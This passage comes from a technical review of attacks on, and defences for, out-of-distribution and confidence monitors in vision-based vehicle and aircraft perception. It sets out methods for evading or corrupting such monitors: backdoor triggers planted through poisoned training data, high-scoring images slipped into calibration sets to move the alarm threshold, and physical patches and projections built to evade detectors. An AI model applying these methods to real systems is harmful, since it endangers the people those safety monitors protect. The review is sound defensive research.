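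Training data can matter as much as the method. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues added 500,000 images for both methods and trained a slightly different network for longer, ATD's average under missed-alarm attacks rose to 79.8%, nearly matching HALO's, which rose only to 80.1%. HALO stayed about 5 points ahead under false-alarm attacks.

Most of HALO's advantage over TRADES comes from adding attacked outliers. In a separate comparison that kept the classifiers' robustness about equal, adding them raised the average AUROC from 71.9% to 90.2% without an attack and from 60.8% to 77.9% under a missed-alarm attack. The term with the doubled change then added about 2 points to each.

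Making the score robust also lowers the network's accuracy at its main task. HALO's classifier correctly labelled 84.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and 47.6% when an attack altered the images to make it mislabel them. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a plain network of a different design on the same dataset, and it correctly labelled 90.1% of unaltered images. A monitor that resists manipulation but makes the perception network less accurate may not make the system safer.

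### Harder datasets and traffic signs

HALO's protection mostly disappears on CIFAR-100. Its average AUROC was 77.2% without an attack, 52.0% under either attack alone and 30.1% under both. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, HALO averaged 66.3% without an attack and about 52% under either attack alone, even with an attack budget of only 2/255.

When Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained HALO on 25, 50 and 75 of the CIFAR-100 classes, the results changed only modestly. They suggest that the size of the dataset or the variety of its images may matter more than the number of classes, but leave the cause open.

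On German traffic signs, by contrast, HALO's AUROC was 99.8% without an attack, 98.3% under either attack alone and 94.3% under both together, compared with 97.9%, about 92% and 81.0% for ATD. These results don't justify Lyons Keenan and colleagues' suggestion to use HALO in the real world, because the OOD images were close-up photographs of textures, which look nothing like road signs. The test also used single signs at 32 by 32 pixels, so it provides little evidence about finding a sign in a street scene.

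Engineers can adjust HALO by weighting the attacks on ordinary images and outliers differently, for example if missed alarms are worse than false ones. The best settings for each direction of attack improved the average AUROC by less than a point. The choice of score made a larger difference. On the same trained network, energy and generalised entropy reached 80.0% under missed-alarm attacks, the MSP 78.5% and the relative Mahalanobis distance 74.4%. The Mahalanobis figure may be too high, because the attack targeted the probabilities instead of the distance.

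HALO adds no computation when the monitor runs, but the network has to be trained with it. Training the small CIFAR-10 network took about 75 minutes on one H100 graphics processor, and a large perception network would take far longer. A manufacturer that has already tested and certified its network would have to retrain it, then test and certify it again.

### Smoothing the score over noisy copies

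ROSS, which Stoica and colleagues published in May 2026, leaves the network unchanged. It computes an existing score on 25 noisy copies of the image and combines the median of those scores with their spread. ROSS works with scores that are higher for more normal images, so the example below uses confidence.

For example, if five copies have confidences of 0.70, 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.95, the median is 0.80. The distances from the median are 0.10, 0.02, 0, 0.03 and 0.15. The median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 0.03.

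Stoica and colleagues found that confidence tends to vary more between noisy copies of an OOD image, so ROSS rewards a small spread. It can't reward every stable image, because some very unusual images get a steady, low confidence. The reward therefore applies only above a level c, which 95% of held-out ordinary images exceed. If M is the median and d the spread, then

ROSS = M, if M is at most c
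ROSS = c + (M − c) × (1 + λ/d), if M is above c.

With c = 0.60 and λ = 0.05, the image above scores 0.60 + 0.20 × 2.67 = 1.13. An image with the same median and a spread of 0.10 scores 0.90, and one with a median of 0.50 scores 0.50 regardless of its spread.

Under this formula, the reward never moves an image across c, so a monitor whose threshold is exactly c raises the same alarms as it would with the median alone. The spread affects the alarms only if the threshold is higher than c. On unattacked CIFAR-10 images, ROSS with generalised entropy (GEN) lowered the FPR95 from 53.8% for the median to 45.8%, so the threshold in that test was presumably above c. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the average AUROCs of ROSS and the median were within 0.03 points of each other, so the median accounts for most of ROSS's performance there.

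The next table shows the effect of ROSS under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, again as AUROC averages over six OOD datasets.

| Base score | Missed alarm, alone | Missed alarm, with ROSS | False alarm, alone | False alarm, with ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 3.76% | 52.65% | 27.89% | 52.29% |
| Energy | 3.24% | 51.17% | 20.79% | 56.99% |
| GEN | 3.51% | 54.32% | 26.04% | 56.85% |
| fDBD | 17.86% | 58.81% | 35.54% | 59.10% |

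The gains are large because the undefended scores are so bad. Even the best version of ROSS ranks attacked images only slightly better than chance. Under missed-alarm attacks, the FPR95 for the MSP fell from 99.99% to 89.83%, so about nine in ten attacked OOD images still get through. ROSS is more useful at 4/255, where its AUROC is about 70% for the MSP and 74% for fDBD in both attack directions. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, the AUROC of every version stayed below 50%.

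### Did the attack on ROSS target ROSS?

The attacks in the table followed the gradient of the base score and did not account for the noise, the median or the reward. Stoica and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that targeted ROSS directly, averaging gradients over the noise. It was weaker than the main attack, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher and the FPR95 about 7 points lower.

They argue that this result is expected in theory, because averaging helps only when the noise is much stronger than theirs, and the base score gives a more precise direction. They may be right, but an attacker who knows the whole defence can always use the simpler attack, so a weaker adaptive attack may only mean that its search worked badly. The test used five noisy copies instead of 25 and a budget of 4/255, and they give only the two approximate differences. They also report that gradient-free attacks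 could not reliably degrade ROSS within 8/255. The figures for ROSS are best read as upper limits that a better attack might lower.

Adding more noise doesn't solve the problem, because it also obscures the information the monitor relies on. These are the AUROC values for ROSS with GEN on CIFAR-10.

| Standard deviation of the noise | No attack | Missed alarm, 4/255 | Missed alarm, 8/255 | False alarm, 8/255 |
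|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 55.7% | 18.9% | 44.8% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 66.7% | 43.9% | 54.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 71.6% | 54.3% | 56.9% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 57.2% | 50.5% | 55.8% |

At 0.25, the monitor is already close to useless without an attack, so an attack hardly makes it worse. A setting of 0.05 looks attractive for small attack budgets, since the monitor loses 5 fewer points on unattacked images than it does at 0.1, and about as many under a missed-alarm attack at 4/255.

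Smoothing with Gaussian noise can in principle provably limit how far an attack raises the median score. If an attack moves the image by a straight-line distance r, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the new median cannot exceed a certain percentile of the original noisy scores. That percentile is the share of a Gaussian distribution that lies below r/σ standard deviations above the mean. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values. If each changes by 8/255, r is about 1.74 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), which is 17 standard deviations of the noise in ROSS. The limit is then practically the highest score possible, so it gives no useful guarantee. Even at 1/255 the limit is the 98.5th percentile, and 25 noisy copies are too few to estimate that reliably.

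The 25 copies add little delay on a graphics processor that can process them all at once. Stoica and colleagues measured 11.4 milliseconds per image, compared with 9.6 for the MSP alone. A small processor in a vehicle might have to run the copies one after another, which would take up to 25 times as long.

### Proving a limit with interval bounds

Interval bound propagation starts with a range for each pixel and works forward through the network, layer by layer, to calculate a range that must contain every score an attacker could produce within those pixel ranges. It does this without searching for attacks.

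A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show the steps. The inputs are 0.5 and 0.4, and the attacker can change each by up to 0.1, so x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The neurons compute

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂).

The difference x₁ − x₂ is smallest at 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and largest at 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Negative values become zero, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.3. In the same way, h₂ lies between 0.7 and 1.1.

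Now let the logit of class 1 exceed that of class 2 by 2h₁ + h₂ − 0.7. This lead is 0.4 for the original input, which gives a confidence of 60%. Its upper limit is 0.6 + 1.1 − 0.7 = 1.0, and its lower limit is 0 + 0.7 − 0.7 = 0. The confidence therefore cannot exceed 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever confidence is below 80%, no change within the budget can prevent the alarm.

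The limit is safe but not exact. An attacker needs a low x₂ to maximize h₁ but a high x₂ to maximize h₂, so no input can reach the limit. The largest lead an attacker can achieve is 0.8, which gives a confidence of 69%. With an alarm threshold of 70%, the monitor would still be safe, but this calculation could not prove it. In a deep network, the gap between the calculated limit and the achievable value grows from layer to layer until the limit is too loose to be useful, unless training keeps the gap small.

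GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection; Bitterwolf and colleagues, 2020) calculates an upper limit on the difference between every pair of logits for each outlier. It uses these to calculate an upper limit on the confidence, then trains the network to lower that limit. At first the limits are so large that they would dominate the training loss, so GOOD uses their logarithm and increases the perturbation budget gradually.

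A second problem is that the outliers used with CIFAR-10 still included pictures of CIFAR-10 classes after filtering. Forcing low confidence around a picture of a dog among the outliers also lowers confidence on the dogs in CIFAR-10. GOOD80 therefore applies the worst-case limit only to the 80% of outliers in each batch where it is easiest to achieve, and trains on the rest without accounting for attacks.

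The table shows results for CIFAR-10 classifiers with CIFAR-100 images as the OOD data. The attack changes only the OOD images, with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255.

| Network | Classification accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, strongest attack found | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0% |
| Outlier Exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| ACET | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% |
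| GOOD80 | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD90 | 90.2% | 81.7% | 51.5% | 49.6% |
| GOOD100 | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

A guarantee of 0% means that the limits are too loose to prove anything, not that an attack could reduce the AUROC to zero. ACET has by far the best result against the attacks that Bitterwolf and colleagues tried, but its true worst case could be anywhere from 0% to 74.5%. For GOOD100, the worst case must lie between 54.2% and 54.7%. This is the narrowest range of any of the networks, but GOOD100 also does worst on unattacked images.

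Proofs work better when OOD images are easier to distinguish from ordinary ones. For a house-number classifier, GOOD100 guaranteed an AUROC of 97.3% against CIFAR-100 images at a budget of 0.03 (about 7.7/255). Its classification accuracy was 96.3%, slightly above the plain network's 95.5%. Guaranteeing low confidence on OOD images also reduces accuracy much less than guaranteeing the right label on ordinary images. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 classifier with the latter guarantee, at a budget of 2/255, whose accuracy was only 71.2%.

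### What a certificate covers

For one photograph of a chimpanzee, GOOD80 guarantees that no change of up to 0.01 per pixel value can raise the confidence in any CIFAR-10 class to 22.7%. Confidence split evenly across the ten classes would be 10% each. The guarantee covers every attack within that limit, known or unknown.

The certificate covers only that photograph, however, not unusual images in general. The limits may be much looser for kinds of images missing from the tests. The certificate also doesn't cover larger changes or false-alarm attacks, since GOOD sets no lower limit on the confidence for ordinary images. In operation, the monitor receives only the altered image and has no way to identify the original, so the guaranteed AUROC describes a test set and doesn't certify individual alarm decisions.

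ProoD, a 2022 follow-up by the same three researchers, divides the work between two networks. An ordinary classifier gives the class probabilities, and a second network, trained with interval bounds, estimates the probability q that the image is in-distribution. With m classes, the combined probability of class k is

q × pₖ + (1 − q)/m.

If there are ten classes and the bounds keep q below 0.2, the confidence in any class cannot exceed 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28, even if the classifier is completely certain. The classifier needs no interval bounds, so training for the guarantee need not reduce its accuracy.

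Cheng's 2021 activation-pattern monitor uses similar bounds to prevent false alarms. It accepts every pattern that a small change to a training image might produce. If the input to the small network above were a training image, the monitor would store both 11 and 01, because only the first neuron can drop to zero.

If ten neurons can each be on or off for one training image, the monitor has to accept all 1,024 patterns, including many that no change to the image could produce. There is no guarantee against missed alarms with Cheng's monitor or false alarms with GOOD.

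### Comparing the defences

The CIFAR-10 results for HALO and ROSS are reasonably comparable because both use a ResNet-18, the same six OOD datasets, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 40 attack steps. The figures for ACET and GOOD use a smaller budget and only CIFAR-100 images. Detection percentages are AUROC values.

| Defence | Classification accuracy | No attack | Missed-alarm attack | False-alarm attack | Guarantee | Cost in operation |
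|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HALO | 84.2% | 91.1% | 79.6% | 77.8% | None | That of the base score |
| ROSS with fDBD | Unchanged | 86.6% | 58.8% | 59.1% | None | 25 forward passes |
| ACET (2.6/255) | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | Not tested | None | One forward pass |
| GOOD80 (2.6/255) | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | Not tested | At least 42.3% for missed alarms | One forward pass |
| Cheng's pattern monitor | Unchanged | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | No false alarms near training images | One forward pass and a lookup |

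HALO is the better choice for a manufacturer that can retrain its network and accept some loss of accuracy. ROSS suits a network that can't be retrained. Stoica and colleagues recommend it as a first line of defence, but note that methods such as ALOE may do better against stronger attacks. A proof of robustness is most attractive where unusual inputs differ clearly from ordinary ones, but those inputs are also the easiest for a monitor to detect without one.

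### Is detecting an attack easier than resisting it?

Tramèr (2022) proved that, if computing time doesn't matter, building a monitor that rejects attacked images is not much easier than building a classifier that labels them correctly. A detector that is robust at one distance can be turned into a classifier that is robust at half that distance.

Here the detector is a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust at distance ε on an image if it accepts the unaltered version with the correct label and either correctly labels or rejects every version within ε. A defender can classify an image that an attacker has moved by up to ε/2 by searching all the images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, then using that image's label.

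The search always succeeds, because the unaltered original is within ε/2 of the attacked version and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is also within ε/2 of the attacked version, and so within ε of the original. The detector never accepts a wrong label at that distance, so the label is always correct.

Nobody could run this classifier, because for a CIFAR image and a detector that is robust at 8/255, it would have to search about 10²⁹³¹ images, covering changes of up to four brightness levels in each of 3,072 values. The proof therefore doesn't provide a practical defence. It also doesn't rule out robust detectors, since a fast one could exist even if no fast robust classifier did.

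One way to check a surprising claim about a monitor's robustness is to compare the classifier it implies with existing ones. If a monitor protected 90% of CIFAR-10 images at 16/255, a classifier with 90% accuracy under attack at 8/255 would have to exist, at least in principle. HALO's classifier reaches 47.6% at 8/255. The claim could still be true, but it would more likely be the result of testing the monitor with a weak attack.

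The proof applies only to images that have a correct label, which OOD images lack. A monitor can therefore reliably reject altered OOD images without implying that a robust classifier exists. This is why GOOD can guarantee low confidence on slightly altered images of house numbers or chimpanzees while its classifier remains vulnerable to ordinary attacks. The proof also assumes that the detector's decision depends on the image alone, so it doesn't limit a monitor that checks the runway's position against satellite navigation.

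## Can the score be manipulated through training data or physical objects?

Experiments on image classifiers show that tampering with training data can manipulate the score. There is much less evidence on physical objects, because few physical tests include a monitor, and hardly any of those monitors compute an OOD or confidence score.

The attacks described so far change the digital image while the system is running. An attacker with access to the training or calibration data can instead weaken the monitor before deployment, and an attacker on the roadside can put an object in front of the camera.

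### A backdoor in the training data

A backdoor is a response that a network learns from tampered training data and gives only when an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Most backdoors change the predicted label. *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods* (Taghavi and Mirzaei, 2024) presents one, BATOD, that changes the confidence score instead. The attacker can alter 10% of the training images but has no access to the finished network. The attacker uses those images to train a substitute network, then follows its gradient to design two triggers for each class.

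The in-trigger causes missed alarms. The attacker has no real OOD images, so the method simulates them by distorting ordinary images, for example with rotation and blur. PGD then finds a small change that makes the substitute assign the distorted images to their original class. The attacker adds the changed images to the training set with that class as their label, and the victim network learns to give high confidence to inputs that contain the trigger.

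The out-trigger causes false alarms. It lowers the substitute model's top probability to just above one half without changing the predicted label, and it can change each pixel value by at most 4/255. If the attacker added these images to the training set with only their correct labels, the network would learn to be confident about them, so the attacker adds each image once under every label. With ten classes, the training loss on these copies is lowest when the network gives each class a probability of 10%, which is the lowest possible MSP.

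The table shows the AUROC of an MSP monitor on the backdoored networks. In the last column, OOD images carry in-triggers and ordinary images carry out-triggers.

| Familiar images | Without triggers | With triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Common street objects (Cityscapes) | 84.1% | 2.3% |
| Faces of 25 celebrities (PubFig) | 97.9% | 2.7% |
| Brain scans (ADNI) | 95.3% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 7.3% |
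| CIFAR-100 | 90.5% | 9.3% |

All five tasks are classification tasks, including the one with street objects. Nine older backdoor attacks, designed to change labels, left the Cityscapes AUROC between 44% and 60%. The monitor seems to work normally when no trigger is present, so an ordinary acceptance test would probably not reveal the backdoor.

Taghavi and Mirzaei also tried seven defences against backdoors. One looks for training images whose loss falls unusually fast, and another removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to changes in their weights. On Cityscapes, the AUROC with triggers was still only 9% to 16% after any of the seven. Changing the score didn't help much either. ODIN reached 7.3% and a nearest-neighbour detector 2.5%, although the attacker had designed the triggers against the MSP. The most successful defence removed neurons in a vision transformer and raised the AUROC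 to 53.1%, about as good as chance.

The triggers in these results cover the whole image, so the attacker still has to alter the camera's digital output during operation. The backdoor only spares the attacker from needing the deployed network or a new search for every image. The triggers are also adversarial changes, which can fool even a network that nobody has tampered with. Taghavi and Mirzaei's comparisons don't include the same triggers on a cleanly trained network, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from the poisoned data.

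The paper's figures for a single trigger type also disagree. With only in-triggers, the Cityscapes AUROC is 19.8% in one table and 2.5% in another. The paper also states that the number of available images must be at least twice the square of the number of classes. For CIFAR-100 that would be 20,000 images, but 10% of its training set is only 5,000. Given these inconsistencies, the attack is best treated as an early demonstration.

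### Backdoors without a pixel trigger

BATOD seems to have had no direct successor in 2025 or 2026, but related work covers some of what it leaves open. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) describes a backdoor that needs no added pattern. The paper poisons a CIFAR-10 class by adding all the images from a group of related CIFAR-100 classes. If someone added pictures of lorries to the class "runway", for example, the network could learn to classify a lorry as a runway, and the attacker would then need only a real lorry to trigger the backdoor.

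A backdoor like this would probably also affect a monitor, because the added images are part of the training data and the network has learned to label them confidently. This is an inference, since the work is about finding backdoored classifiers and doesn't measure a monitor's missed alarms.

*Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes an attack on another kind of detector, one that should reject photographs or videos held up to a face-recognition camera. Poisoned training data made the detector accept images containing a trigger as live faces, with little loss of overall accuracy.

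The gradient can also help to find backdoors. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) runs what amounts to a missed-alarm attack on a set of OOD images and measures how far their scores move towards normal on average. An unusually large movement suggests a backdoor. A company that receives a network from a supplier could run this test before building a monitor on it, if it has the weights.

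### Contaminated calibration data

An attacker can also tamper with the images used to set the threshold, without changing the network. Suppose an engineer scores 1,000 clean images and sets the threshold at the 950th-lowest score. The monitor then flags the 50 images that score higher, a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Now suppose someone adds 50 images that score higher than all the clean ones. The set now has 1,050 images, and 95% of that is 997.5, so the engineer sets the threshold at the 998th score. This is also the 998th clean score, because all the added images score higher. Only two clean images now cause an alarm, so the false-alarm rate falls to 0.2%.

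The monitor now accepts far more unusual inputs, though the engineer might see the change as an improvement. If the clean scores follow a bell curve, the threshold moves from about 1.6 to 2.9 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores of OOD images have the same spread but average two standard deviations higher, the share of OOD images that the monitor accepts rises from 36% to 81%.

Other changes to the calibration set have very different effects.

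| Change to the 1,000 clean images | Threshold | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 950th clean score | 5% |
| Add 50 that score above all of them | 998th clean score | 0.2% |
| Add 53 that score above all of them | Lowest added score | 0% |
| Add 50 that score below all of them | 948th clean score | 5.2% |
| Add 1,000 that score below all of them | 900th clean score | 10% |
| Remove the 50 highest | 903rd clean score | 9.7% |

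An attacker who adds 53 high-scoring images can choose the threshold. Causing false alarms by adding images is much harder, since doubling the false-alarm rate takes 1,000 low-scoring images. Deleting the highest-scoring clean images is a far more effective way to cause false alarms.

Contamination can also happen by accident. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, studied this for monitors that flag an input if too few calibration images score at least as high. They proved that

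clean false-alarm rate ≤ α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (1 − α − F),

where α is the target rate, n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of clean and contaminating images, and F is the average share of contaminating images at or below the threshold. In the example with 50 added images, F is 0 and the limit is 0.25%, close to the 0.2% found by counting. If half the contaminating images scored below the threshold, the limit would be 2.8%. Accidental contamination therefore usually does less damage than an attacker who picks only high-scoring images.

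Bashari and colleagues tested a nearest-neighbour detector with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary images and six other datasets as the outliers. They aimed for a false-alarm rate of 1%. When 5% of the calibration images were outliers, the actual false-alarm rate was 0.4%, and a detector calibrated on clean images caught 1.96 times as many outliers. The training data contained the same proportion of outliers in both cases, so the comparison isolates the effect of the threshold.

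Deleting the most suspicious 5% of the calibration images removed too many and raised the false-alarm rate to 3.6%. Having a person check the images with the 50 highest scores and remove only the real outliers worked better. This kept the false-alarm rate at 0.8% and caught 1.79 times as many outliers as the contaminated monitor.

In the worked example, such a check would find all 50 added images if they looked unusual. An attacker could evade the check by adding normal-looking photographs altered to score high, which a reviewer might well keep. The engineer could instead assume that up to 50 of the 1,050 images are bad and set the threshold at the 950th score. This restores the 5% rate if the assumption is right, but if all the images are clean, the monitor flags 9.5% of them.

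Two methods provide formal guarantees against poisoned calibration data. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) limits how far an attacker can move the threshold by slightly altering a given number of calibration images. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) also covers poisoned training data. Both protect lists of plausible classes for an image, so engineers would have to adapt them for an OOD monitor.

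### Physical objects and monitors

An attacker who can't alter the digital image can still print a patch, project light onto a sign or carry an object into view. To fool the monitor as well as the perception model, the attacker would optimize the pattern for the same joint objective as in a digital attack, averaged over the distances, angles and lighting conditions in which the camera might see it.

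No published test appears to have used a physical object to manipulate the score of an OOD or confidence monitor and reported how often it worked. In the survey by Schotschneider and colleagues, only one of 16 monitors is meant to catch physical adversarial inputs. It compares the network's softmax probabilities before and after altering the image. The group that developed it presented a detector called VisionGuard in *Real-Time Detectors for Digital and Physical Adversarial Inputs to Perception Systems* (2020). Of the physical tests, this comes closest to testing a confidence monitor, but catching attacks on a classifier doesn't show that a monitor would resist an attack on its own score.

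*SLAP* (2020) tested a physical attack against a different kind of detector, SentiNet, which finds the region of an image that most influenced the classifier and tests whether pasting it onto other images affects their classification in the same way. The attack projected light onto a stop sign to prevent networks from recognising it. Indoor videos of the sign covered distances of 1 to 12 metres and angles of up to 30 degrees to either side. SentiNet was tested on 100 random frames from these videos for each of two traffic-sign classifiers at each lighting level, and it missed 93% to 100% of them.

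In dim light, the projection also fooled both classifiers in over 99% of frames, so it must usually have fooled the classifier and SentiNet at the same time. Whether it did so in brighter light is less clear. At the brightest level, SentiNet still missed about 95% of the frames, but the projection fooled one of the classifiers in only 13%. The attack wasn't designed to evade SentiNet, which may have done badly because the light covers much of the sign and leaves no small region to stand out.

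A patch detector that works against one printed patch may not work against another. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that the patch detector NAPGuard was an effective defence against a printed patch photographed in 540 frames. *AdvSerial* (2026) reports tests of patches against pedestrian detectors. NAPGuard flagged more than 350 of 525 real-world images with some older patches, but only one with the paper's new patch, which avoids the sharp seams that reveal the others.

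*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) describes a monitor that checks whether an object detector and a segmentation network find the same objects in the same places. The paper reports that a physical patch made the detector miss traffic signs and that the monitor caught the attack in real time. In the digital tests, each attack targeted only one of the networks, at a budget of 16/255. An attack that targeted both networks and made their errors agree would be a harder test.

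*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes a physical attack designed to evade consistency checks. A person opens a patterned umbrella, and a drone following them draws too small a box around them. The drone responds as if the person were moving away and flies closer. The pattern keeps the false box consistent with the scene and from one frame to the next, and the paper reports that the attack evades recent monitors that check for this. The result shows that a physical attack can be designed to evade a monitor, but these monitors don't compute an OOD score, so it doesn't show that such an attack can manipulate one.

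### Viewpoint, printing and time

An object's size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so a patch that covers 100 by 100 pixels at 5 metres covers only 25 by 25 at 20 metres, and the camera loses most of the patch's fine detail. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) notes that changes in distance and viewing angle weaken patches, and that most researchers have tested them mainly on digital images.

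Printing also changes the pattern, so *We Can Always Catch You* (2021) simulated the loss of detail and brightness in printing when it adjusted a patch to evade a detector that recognises known patches. The search stopped when the simulated print evaded the detector, which is weaker evidence than a photograph of a real print evading it.

These effects don't necessarily help the monitor. A blurred patch may no longer fool the network, so a missed alarm matters less, but it may also become too weak to trigger a detector while still hiding an object. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) adds a test pattern to each image and treats its disappearance as a sign of a patch. In tests on 1,960 photographs of printed patches in 14 situations, the method missed some patches because they were too weak to affect the test pattern.

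A conspicuous patch might raise an OOD score, so the attacker would have to find a pattern that offsets the increase. Causing a false alarm could be much easier, because the monitor is supposed to flag unusual scenes and an attacker might only have to put a strange object in the road.

A moving camera gives the monitor several frames in which to detect an attack. *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (2023) sets out conditions under which combining frames works better than judging each one separately. Suppose a monitor takes a majority vote over 11 frames and its errors are independent. The vote catches the attack 92% of the time if the monitor flags 70% of attacked frames, but only 25% of the time if it flags 40%, which is worse than using a single frame.

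Raising the alarm after any single flagged image would avoid this problem but cause many false alarms. In the road test of *SLAP*, a car approached the sign from 18 metres to about 7 metres at 10 to 15 km/h. At ten images a second, the approach yields about 26 to 40 images. If a monitor had an independent 5% chance of flagging each ordinary image, it would raise at least one false alarm in 79% of ordinary approaches of 30 images.

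Successive frames aren't independent, because they show the same object from similar positions. A patch that fools the monitor in one frame will often fool it in the next, so a long run of accepted frames may be little more reassuring than one.

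## What does a manipulable score mean for the safety of the whole system?

If an attacker can manipulate the score, the absence of an alarm is no evidence that the network's output is correct. The resulting harm depends on what the system does with that output and how it responds to an alarm.

If the monitor accepts a runway box in the wrong place, the aircraft may steer by a false position. Other errors that a monitor misses are harmless. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, give the example of a car that overlooks a pedestrian on the pavement. They also note that mistaking a 30 speed limit for a 20 is less serious than mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit. Many accidental errors are harmless, but an attacker can aim for the dangerous ones.

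A false alarm makes a car brake or hand control to the driver, and it makes an aircraft go around (break off the landing and climb away to try again). Pilots train for go-arounds, and a single one rarely does harm. But if the alarm returns on every approach, the crew has to land without the vision system.

A better fallback makes false alarms less disruptive. Ferreira and colleagues describe systems that respond to an alarm by switching to a backup sensor or by examining the doubtful part of the scene at higher resolution. A car that can do this needs to brake only if the second check also fails, so its designer can set a more sensitive threshold.

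### From single frames to minutes of driving

At 30 frames a second, a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary frames raises 90 false alarms a minute, even though its error rate may look good in a benchmark. A car cannot brake for each alarm, so the system has to combine them over time.

One possible rule is to react only after five flagged frames in a row. If false alarms were independent, they would trigger a reaction about once in 31 hours. The rule delays the reaction by at least a sixth of a second, during which a car at 108 km/h travels 5 metres. If the monitor flags 95% of failed frames, it flags all of the first five 77% of the time, and it flags five in a row within the first ten 97% of the time.

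In practice, false alarms come in clusters. Low sun might raise the score for three seconds in every minute, which is 5% of the frames, and the car would brake every minute. Requiring five flagged frames in a row also helps an attacker, who can prevent the reaction by suppressing the alarm in every fifth frame. If the car reacted to any five flagged frames out of the last ten, the attacker would have to suppress at least six in ten. But even if false alarms were independent and occurred in 5% of frames, this rule would cause a false reaction about every 19 minutes.

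The second calculation concerns failures that nobody notices. If perception fails on 1% of frames and the monitor independently misses 5% of those failures, the share of frames that fail unnoticed is

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05%.

That is about one frame a minute. Such failures may do little harm if they are spread out evenly, because software that tracks objects from frame to frame can often bridge a single bad one. But an hour of driving contains 54 of them, and if they all occurred in a row, a car moving at 108 km/h would travel 54 metres on wrong information.

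The multiplication is valid only if the monitor misses 5% of the failures that occur on the road. A joint attack breaks this assumption because the attacker searches for images on which the network fails and the monitor raises no alarm. In Gursoy and Mansard's test on image classifiers, the best joint attack caused such undetected failures on 86% to 99% of images. The 0.05% figure does not apply under such an attack, and reducing the monitor's miss rate on accidental failures from 5% to 1% might not help at all.

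An engineer could try to include the probability that someone attacks the car. That probability depends on attackers' motives and opportunities, which may change as soon as an attack method becomes public, so recorded driving is a poor basis for estimating it.

### Measuring the effect on the system

Guerin and colleagues propose three metrics that measure what a monitor does for the system. They assign each situation a safety value, which falls sharply in a collision, for example, and a mission value, which reflects progress towards the goal. The metrics compare the averages of these values:

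safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it

residual hazard = safety with perfect perception − safety with the monitor

availability cost = progress without the monitor − progress with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system, so a designer can see how much hazard the monitor removed. The safety gain is negative if the monitor made the system more dangerous.

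Guerin and colleagues tested a pedestrian-braking system in CARLA, a driving simulator. A pedestrian steps out between parked cars, and an object detector has to find the pedestrian in time. The monitor stops the car if the image contrast is too low or if objects appear implausibly from one frame to the next. They ran 53 simulations with faults such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels. They also tested an emergency-landing system for drones on 420 aerial images, most of them artificially degraded. In both tests, they scored the monitor separately on recognising perception errors and on the outcome for the system.

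| Test | What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Detector errors in each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Car | Collisions and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone | Unsafe landing zones rejected | 0.805 | 0.195 | Not applicable |
| Drone | Safety of the zone finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | Not applicable |

Over the whole simulation, the car's monitor prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. Measured frame by frame, it seems to do better, removing three quarters of the hazard with little loss of driving time. Part of the 80% reduction comes from the test's rules, under which the car stops instantly at the first alarm and never restarts. But a car that repeatedly stopped and restarted in traffic would also have problems.

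The drone's monitor removed 80% of the hazard by the first measure and 34% by the second. If the monitor rejects a safe landing zone and no other is available, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is. An attacker could therefore cause a dangerous landing just by triggering a false alarm. Evaluations that treat false alarms only as a loss of availability would miss this risk.

Neither test included a deliberate attack, and neither monitor used a differentiable confidence or OOD score. The tests are evidence that success on single frames doesn't guarantee success for the system, which could be true of any monitor. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, found that some researchers nonetheless treat a detector's recall or accuracy as a measure of safety. They argue that even a system that works 99% of the time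 can cause serious hazards in the remaining 1%.

### What the runway monitors achieved

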